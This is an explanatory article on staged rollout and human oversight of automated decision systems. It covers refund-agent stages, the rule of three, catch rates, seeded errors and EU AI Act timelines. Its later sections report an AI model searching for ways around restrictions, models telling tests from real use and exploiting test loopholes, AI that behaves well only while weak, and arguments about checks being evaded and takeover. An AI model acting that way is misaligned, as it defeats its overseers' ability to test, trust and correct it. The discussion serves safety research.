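# Staged Deployment and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

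## What staged deployment and human oversight are

Staged deployment means using an automated system first where its mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, then extending its use as evidence about how well it works accumulates. Human oversight means that a person reviews or monitors what the system does, or can stop it. Organisations combine the two when they use software to make decisions in medicine, policing, driving or customer service.

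### A refund agent in four stages

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, to handle refund requests. At first the agent runs in shadow mode. It reads every request and records what it would do, but a clerk still decides each case without seeing the agent's answer. The shop later compares their decisions. Next, the agent proposes a decision on each request, which takes effect only if the clerk approves it. Then the agent settles requests below €50 by itself while the clerk watches a live list and can reverse or halt payments; larger requests still need approval. Finally, the agent settles all requests alone.

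A human is in the loop when the clerk must approve each refund before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the agent pays small refunds by itself and the clerk can step in. Once the agent handles refunds of any size, the shop may keep the clerk watching or only check a sample of finished cases. Sampling takes less staff time, but it finds mistakes after they have happened. That delay matters much more for a wrongly refused benefit claim than for a €30 refund paid in error.

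An exit criterion is the evidence the shop requires before moving from one stage to the next. To leave shadow mode, the agent might have to agree with a senior clerk on 98% of 2,000 requests, with no disagreement worth more than €200. To let the agent pay small sums alone, the shop might set a maximum error rate. The €50 limit keeps each mistake small but doesn't make mistakes less frequent. To keep relying on the clerk for large sums, the shop might also require the clerk to reject at least 45 of 50 wrong proposals that a manager has planted in the queue. The shop should write down these thresholds before it sees the results, since anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that they meet.

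Software teams already work this way. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows that change code repositories, recommends starting with reports only, then previewing proposed changes, then running a "shadow evaluation" if the team needs one, and only then allowing changes to the live system. Despite its name, GitHub's shadow evaluation does make changes, but to a temporary target separate from the live system, so that the team can check permissions, duplicates and other mechanics. The shop's equivalent would be to let the agent pay refunds into test accounts, which would expose double payments but not poor decisions about which refunds to pay.

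### Shadow mode and supervised use

Shadow mode estimates how often the agent is wrong by comparing its decisions with those of a clerk who works independently. The estimate depends on the clerk's accuracy, so when the two disagree, someone has to find out which of them was wrong. GitHub advises teams to store each prediction when the workflow makes it, rather than reconstruct it later from logs, and to record who made each correction, because not every correction can be trusted.

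Shadow mode cannot show how well the clerk would review the agent's decisions, because the clerk is not reviewing anything. It also cannot show how customers will behave once the agent controls the money. If customers learn that reporting a parcel as "arrived broken" brings an instant refund, more of them may make that claim falsely.

Supervised use begins when the clerk sees the agent's proposal before deciding. The shop can now observe the agent and the clerk working together, but it can no longer compare the agent's proposals with decisions the clerk made independently. An approval may mean that the clerk checked the case and agreed, or that the clerk approved the proposal without checking.

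This is why staged deployment and human oversight belong together. The clerk's review makes it acceptable to let a partly tested agent handle real refunds, but the supervised stage should also test how well that review works. Suppose 2% of refund decisions are still wrong after the clerk's review. The agent might err in 10% of cases and the clerk catch four errors in five, or the agent might err in 2% of cases and the clerk catch none. If the shop then removes the clerk, the error rate rises to 10% in the first case and stays at 2% in the second. The shop could not have predicted which would happen from the final outcomes alone.

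### What an overseer is supposed to do

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper defines human oversight as active involvement, in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A clerk who watches the system but corrects none of its wrong decisions would fail that test.

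Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight. For the refund clerk they come to this:

- a working button to reverse the agent's decision;
- access to the order history, the courier's records and whatever else the case turns on;
- real authority to disagree, without fear of punishment for doing so;
- intentions that fit the role, which a bonus for the number of cases closed per hour could easily spoil.

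The same paper warns against using human review to justify deploying a poor system. An organisation that expects reviewers to catch errors may put off the testing that would have found them.

### The vocabulary of oversight errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or take the absence of a warning to mean nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence. Its psychological causes, mainly to do with attention, need separate treatment. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, which is called a commission error. For example, an automated agent proposes a refund for a lost parcel, and a clerk approves it although the courier's record shows a signature. People can also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is called an omission error. This happens when the agent does not flag a customer's fourth "lost" parcel of the month as suspicious,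 so the clerk does not check it.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes as the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's even when the algorithm is shown to be more accurate. A clerk shows algorithm aversion if he once saw the agent pay a fraudster and has since overruled it on hunches that are wrong more often than the agent is.

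The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that a safeguard stops. If the agent proposes 20 harmful refunds and the clerk blocks 18, the catch rate is 90%. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the overseer changes or rejects. If the clerk changes 20 of 1,000 proposals, the override rate is 2%.

Organisations can read the override rate straight from their logs. The catch rate is harder to get, because it requires knowing about the errors that nobody noticed. Let *e* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of correct proposals that the clerk wrongly rejects. Counting every wrong proposal as harmful,

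override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

That is one observed number and three unknown ones. The following two shops have identical override rates:

| Per 1,000 requests | Good agent, careful clerk | Poor agent, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals the clerk stops | 18 | 20 |
| Correct proposals the clerk rejects | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
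| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions that go through | 4 | 80 |

An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have checked each case and agreed, or they may have stopped checking, so the EDPS treats the figure as a reason to ask questions about their independent judgement. A high override rate is also ambiguous, since it can come from a bad system or from algorithm aversion.

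One way to test an overseer is to mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, in with real cases and count how many the overseer stops. The EDPS describes a version of this in baggage screening, where software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and shows screeners which ones they missed.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems in certain regulated products, covered by Annex I, and systems for sensitive uses covered by Annex III, including education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. A program that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, but a refund agent probably is not.

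The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term used in the article. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

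Laux and Ruschemeier find the Act's wording on automation bias odd in several respects. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The duty to enable awareness of it falls on the provider, who develops the system, but the deployer, who uses it, controls workload, training and staffing, which all affect the bias. (Article 26 does require deployers to assign competent, trained and supported people.) A provider might also think a warning notice is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, and they suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on everyone. A supervised stage with seeded errors could be a fairly cheap way to run such a test.

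None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were under development.

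| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, for Annex III uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for Annex I products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 57, regulatory sandboxes | Each member state needs one in operation by 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61, real-world testing | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies already |

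The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The Act comes closest to staged deployment in its rules on testing. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time before marketing it, under a plan agreed with a public authority. Companies may also test high-risk systems on real cases outside a sandbox. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the amended text, sets out the conditions. The authority must approve the company's testing plan, but where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months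 and can be extended once for up to six more. Article 61, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires test subjects to give informed consent first.

The stated purpose of such a test is to gather reliable data and verify that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include human oversight under Article 14, so a test can examine the overseers as well as the software. The Act permits these tests but does not require them, so a company may go to market without running one.

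Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract needs such a decision, when a law authorises it with safeguards, or when the person consents. The European Union's 2026 regulation states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on the use of personal data.

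In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, on a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the formal division of roles to determine whether a decision was "solely" automated. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that an automated score can itself count as the decision if the final outcome rests decisively on it, even where a human has full power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Article 14 and still be taking automated decisions under Article 22. A loan officer who approves whatever the score suggests may therefore not count as human involvement under the law.

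### The kinds of evidence

Whether this kind of oversight works, and whether early stages prepare anyone for later ones, are empirical questions, and the evidence on them is very uneven in kind. Theory can show how much a run of error-free cases proves, and under what assumptions a result at low stakes holds at high ones, but it cannot show what share of errors a real clerk catches. Controlled experiments can measure that share, because the experimenter plants the errors and knows where they are. They can also isolate what makes people miss errors. However, their participants usually work for only about an hour, on cases where mistakes harm no one.

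Field studies in courts, hospitals and public agencies show what overseers do under real workloads and pressure from managers. Often the researcher does not know the right answer in each case, and for some decisions there may not be one. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a court's judgment can be checked only against another legal procedure. Usage logs and crash records cover far more cases than any study could, and they show how often people intervene and what the reported failures look like, but they omit failures that nobody noticed. Developers' reports are sometimes the only account of how a staged release went and why a company moved to the next step, but the company chose what to include in them.

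## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent has settled 10,000 requests without making a harmful error, and the shop now wants to let it settle a million. An agent that makes an average of one harmful error in every 20,000 decisions would still have about a 61% chance of settling 10,000 requests without one. The clean record therefore puts a likely upper limit on the agent's rate of harmful errors, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

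### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a decision does harm. If *p* is the same for every decision and the decisions are independent of one another, the probability of *n* harmless decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

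*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, and 3/*n* is called the 95% upper bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, if the sample is larger than 30 patients.

For the shop, 10,000 clean decisions give an upper bound of 3 harmful errors per 10,000 decisions, which still allows 300 in the next million. If the agent's error rate were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The bound isn't a forecast, since the true number of errors could be zero.

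The rule can also set exit criteria by converting a tolerable error rate into a required number of decisions. If the shop can tolerate 10 harmful errors per million decisions, it needs 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 decisions without one. A single harmful error along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the requirement to about 474,000 decisions. By the same arithmetic, 2,000 shadow-mode requests with no disagreement worth more than €200 are still consistent with up to 1,500 such disagreements per million.

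Both assumptions can fail. If one fraud ring sends 500 nearly identical claims, the agent's 500 answers are closer to one independent test than to 500. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the trial.

### Harms too rare to test for

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. They calculated that showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier would take about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, if it equalled the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 deaths. They concluded that test-driving alone could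 not establish safety before the cars went on sale. A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but it would expose more people to the cars before anyone knew whether they were safe.

Counting crashes instead of deaths would shorten the test, because crashes are more common. Peter Bishop, a software safety researcher, proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a post to a mailing list. Reading from RAND's graph, he put the requirement at about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and air bags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. That is a fair point about passengers, but the shortcut also requires automated cars' crashes to be about as deadly as other crashes. A low crash rate would not imply a low death rate for a car that rarely scrapes a bumper but sometimes fails to see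 a pedestrian.

The difficulty is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, this observer has only an even chance of seeing another 1,000. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

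Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could close the gap. A developer's track record gives only limited confidence. If a development method has produced six sufficiently reliable programs out of six, and the observer initially knew nothing about the method, the probability that the seventh will also be reliable enough is 7/8. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

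Their more practical suggestion was to avoid needing such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants relied on separate, redundant safety mechanisms. The shop's €50 limit similarly makes a less reliable agent acceptable.

### Adding what was known beforehand

Developers usually know something about a system before a trial starts, from simulations, component tests or similar products. An assessor can use that knowledge through Bayesian statistics, by first judging how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior) and then updating those probabilities with the trial results. But when a trial produces few or no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate.

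Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target", and then calculates with the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. For a clean record, that prior contains just two possibilities: the failure rate is exactly at the target, ε, or it is just above the limit, *p*, that the assessor hopes to rule out. Each clean mile makes the second possibility slightly less credible. For small failure rates, the number of clean miles needed is approximately

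*n* = ln(odds wanted ÷ odds at the start) ÷ (*p* − ε).

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RAND's problem, with *p* set at the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower. Someone who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars meet the target starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. Someone who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. Starting at even odds, the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

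The saving of some 200 million miles comes entirely from being 90% sure, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest this confidence could come from simulations or from checking a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. Whether that evidence justifies 90% rather than 60% is a matter of judgement, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with other defensible values and see whether the decision changes.

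The same approach can tell an organisation how far to extend a rollout. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, a paper from 2014, describes the idea for aircraft: the 2014 paper argues that certifying a new type requires confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, whose clean flights then support six more months with a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much further operation a clean record supports, which they call the confidence horizon. In its simplest form, the calculation starts from the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. Applied to the shop's 10,000 clean decisions, their results come to this:

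| Prior confidence that the agent has no harmful fault | Further decisions the shop can expect to be harmless, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 82% | 10,000 |
| 92% | 50,000 |
| 95% | 1,000,000 |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts out knowing nothing, could be 95% confident about only the next 530 or so decisions. In the bottom row, the shop ends up 95% confident about the next million, but it had to be 95% confident before the trial, so the trial added almost nothing to its confidence.

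Adding vehicles shortens the horizon that a clean record supports. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap. At a 92% prior, that record supports ten more years with the same five. If the operator instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. An exit criterion should therefore set both when the next stage may begin and how fast it may grow.

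These results assume that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap removes all the confidence. Bishop and colleagues also accept that it is not plausible for complex control software that depends on machine learning to have zero faults, though it may be for a simple safety monitor. They offer a version for systems with a very small failure rate, but their shortcut for it is accurate only over short horizons. For an AI refund agent, only the top rows of the table may be worth taking seriously.

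Claims that an assessment is "conservative" need care. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied assessments in which the assessor isn't sure that outcomes are independent. As the clean run gets longer, confidence rises at first but then falls, eventually to zero, because a long clean run could also come from an unreliable system in a long stretch of easy conditions. They also found that crude logs can produce overconfident conclusions. A safety monitor can brake needlessly or fail to brake, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. In one of their examples, recovering from a single failure took about a thousand times more clean decisions when the analysis distinguished the two kinds. The shop should likewise log wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately.

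*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, and warns that cautious upper bounds can also backfire when someone uses them in a later decision. Suppose clerks average 200 harmful errors per million decisions and the agent's upper bound is 300. A shop that compares the clerks' average with the agent's upper bound will keep the clerks, even if the agent's most likely error rate is far lower. To choose between them, the shop should compare best estimates along with their uncertainty. The upper bound is better suited to judging how bad things could get.

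### Measuring the overseer separately

So far the calculations have treated the agent and its overseer as a single system. Before removing the clerk, or relying on the clerk for larger sums, the shop needs to know the catch rate by itself. The number of errors needed to estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *d*².

Estimating a catch rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 140 errors (3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025). If the agent makes one harmful error per 1,000 decisions, the shop would have to wait for about 140,000 decisions. Someone other than the clerk would also have to check all of them for errors the clerk missed.

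A manager can get the same precision in a tenth of the time by planting 140 mistakes among 14,000 requests, and will already know where the mistakes are. The shop must cancel any planted refund that the clerk approves. Fewer planted mistakes give a less precise estimate. If a clerk stops 45 of 50, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

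Seeding also makes it possible to interpret an override rate. In the two shops described earlier, clerks changed 20 of every 1,000 proposals. A manager who reviews those changes finds that in the first shop 18 corrected real errors and two were mistakes by the clerk, while in the second all 20 corrected real errors. Dividing the number of real errors by the share of seeded errors the clerks caught gives 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 wrong proposals in the first shop and 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 in the second.

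This works only if the clerk catches real errors about as often as planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping they would fail on different inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a well-forged courier receipt may fool both the agent and the clerk. Bishop and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of an automatic safety monitor depends on the vehicle it monitors. If the shop replaces its agent, it should measure the clerk's catch rate again, because the new agent may make errors that are harder to spot.

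### What seeding distorts

Airports have long used this method in Threat Image Projection, software that inserts images of weapons into baggage X-rays. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats. They also had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for having deliberately included extra missed images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of images were unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot badly inserted weapons will score well without necessarily being good at finding real ones.

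Seeding also changes the job it measures. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and the inserted images make them more common. The software also gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get. Both may improve their work, which is part of the purpose, but the 88% figure therefore applies to screeners working with the software switched on. An organisation that seeds errors for a month and then stops shouldn't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

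People may also perform differently when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 study of American forensic laboratories, analysts made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its tests. Staff outside the testing sections invent suspects with names, birth dates and street addresses, use police packaging, and submit the evidence through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 such cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

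The shop could similarly build its seeds from real mistakes the agent made in shadow mode, with names and order numbers changed. These seeds would be realistic but would leave out kinds of error that nobody has discovered yet. A clerk who misses obvious seeded errors has a problem, but one who catches them may still miss subtler mistakes.

### Three ways a record misleads

When the clerk stops a wrong refund, the customer's account shows no harm, so a record of outcomes credits the agent for the clerk's work. Counting interventions and near misses (errors that happened to do no harm) corrects this. But an intervention doesn't prove that there was an error. As Salako and Muhammad point out, if a car brakes and stays safe, that doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise using data from before the braking, and the answer depends partly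 on the model they use. Refunds are easier to check because a manager can usually look up whether the parcel arrived.

The raw number of interventions is a poor target. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging self-driving cars by how often the human driver takes over gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of improving safety. They add that a better system probably makes its driver less able to step in when needed, because the driver trusts it more and pays less attention. Fewer takeovers could mean a better car, a less alert driver or both, so the shop should repeat its seeded tests as the agent improves.

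Updates cause a different problem, because the clean record belongs to the old version. In one software project that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testers fixed faults as they found them, and the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes bring smaller gains. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. After each update, the shop should therefore run the new version on stored requests and then in shadow mode before letting it move money again.

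It is harder to say whether the old record still counts for anything. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of keeping either all of the old evidence or none of it. In its example, an unchanged self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count as about 120 clean summer ones. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and covers only a change in conditions; the paper leaves software updates to later work. The shop would be rash to give an updated agent's old record more credit than that without a good reason to think the update did no damage.

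Finally, some incidents never reach the record. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven by humans, but an estimated 382 once unreported ones are included. A company that logs every scrape and compares the total with police reports will make its cars look worse than they are, while missing its own incidents will have the opposite effect. Refund errors are also undercounted, because customers who wrongly receive money seldom complain, and some who are wrongly refused give up.

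The remedy is to audit a random sample of all finished cases, including those nobody complained about. The auditor should decide each case before seeing what the agent and the clerk decided, or the audit may repeat their mistakes. The rule of three also applies here. If the auditor thoroughly checks 3,000 randomly chosen refunds and finds no harmful error, the upper bound on the harmful error rate is one in 1,000, regardless of how many complaints the shop received.

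## Whether lessons from low stakes carry over to high stakes

An audit of €50 refunds is good evidence about €5,000 refunds only if the agent, the customers and the clerk behave much the same when more money is involved. Any organisation that extends a system's use in stages has to make a similar assumption. People disagree about how often this assumption holds for AI and what happens when it fails.

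### The case for learning in use

Real use exposes failures that nobody thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model built to work by itself for long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, which the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it restored limited access.

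In this case, a failure under close watch led to safeguards that a wider release would also need. The evidence is limited because OpenAI judged that the actions its safeguards missed were of low severity, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. But the company probably couldn't have written those tests without the incidents. Similarly, a shop that loses €50 to a forged courier receipt can learn to check receipts before someone forges one for €5,000.

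OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, explains the reasoning behind this practice, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. That view implied that developers should prepare for the jump by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

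The argument therefore depends on continuous progress. Even then, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some models may be too risky for general release. It might limit those models to trusted users, or release tools the models have developed and keep the models in-house.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to where the statement put the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The burden of proof matters because evidence from an early stage is often ambiguous. If the shop's trial shows neither that the agent is safe with €5,000 nor that it is dangerous, the limit stays where it is under an exit criterion but rises under a rule that requires proof of danger.

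### Trial and error with several checks

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, makes a more guarded case. Bowman doubts that developers will soon understand alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend) well enough to predict whether an attempt at it will succeed. He wants them to surround each attempt with largely independent checks, like the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would examine the model's internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour, and keep monitoring the model after release. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training, change it and try again.

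The plan works only if this loop ends after a reasonably small number of attempts and a model that passes every check is very likely to be aligned. Even accurate checks may not ensure the second condition if most attempts produce misaligned models. Suppose the checks catch 95% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, one that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, the chance is about 83%. A long run of failed attempts suggests that the developer is closer to the second situation.

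Repetition can also weaken the checks, because a change in training may remove the warning sign and leave the problem. Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all his checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but that a handful of repeats could let a dangerous model through if they had only two or three checks. He suggests that testers deliberately build misaligned models to see whether any get past. If any do, the checks are inadequate, but catching them all is weaker evidence that the checks work, since testers can build only a few of the possible models.

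Bowman limits the plan to systems of roughly human ability. He expects both assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, partly because such a system might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of.

### Failures that leave no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can watch an AI system fail and correct it only before it is powerful enough to kill or permanently overpower everyone. A comment on the LessWrong essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* says that after that point "failure kills the observer". Safeguards have to work the first time a system is that powerful, but all the evidence for them comes from before then.

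Gradual progress makes the latest lessons more relevant, but, as the comment also points out, it doesn't close the gap. If the shop raised its agent's limit by €50 a week, a single wrong payment would eventually be large enough to bankrupt the shop. Everything it had learned by then would come from payments it could survive.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder whose top nobody can see. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a ladder. That reply is weak, because people climbing one would have the same experience until they reached the last rung. A clean record is evidence only against dangers that would probably have shown up by now. The essay is more persuasive in objecting that the book describes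 accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Those successes show that engineers sometimes succeed even where a failure would be very hard to repair.

A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Staged deployment could improve that last factor, but it could also give developers false confidence if systems behave differently once they have more power.

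### When behaviour changes with the stakes

An AI system might behave well while it has little power, or while it can tell that someone is testing it, and then behave badly once it has more power or is in real use. Similarly, an employee who never steals from petty cash may still steal once he can sign for a million, and years of petty-cash records would give no warning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

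Early deployment solves part of this problem, because the refunds are real and there is no test for the agent to detect. However, an agent may be able to see its own permissions, so one that would act differently with a €50,000 limit could behave well while its limit is €50.

The agent's error rate can rise with the stakes even if it has no hidden plan and its software hasn't changed. Organised fraudsters have far more reason to study an agent that pays out €5,000 than one that pays out €50, so the shop faces harder cases just as its mistakes become more expensive.

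### What makes stakes low

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more exact definition in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long time matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case. When conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while, but its mistakes become training data and it adapts before the losses grow large.

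To put this formally, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, including all its later consequences. Let *k* be the delay before developers can train the system on the results of a decision, counted in decisions. Over *T* decisions, Christiano's goal is for the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than in proportion to

ρ × *k* × √*T*.

Because of the square root, the average shortfall per decision halves when the system makes four times as many decisions. The product ρ*k* is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. For a refund agent that pays at most €50 and settles 1,000 requests between updates, that is about €50,000 if the payments are the only cost. If the agent could also change the shop's bank details, one decision might ruin the business even if the average shortfall were small.

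The argument assumes that someone can score decisions correctly, and Christiano thinks finding a good way to do this is the main difficulty. It also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. Mathematicians can prove the formula for some simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

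Low stakes don't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world in which every large change is slow, but conditions deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. He treats "handling catastrophes" as a separate problem and says he doesn't quite know how to formulate it. A developer who retrains a system after a hundred small failures therefore learns a good deal about low-stakes alignment but perhaps very little about catastrophes.

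### Acting before the evidence arrives

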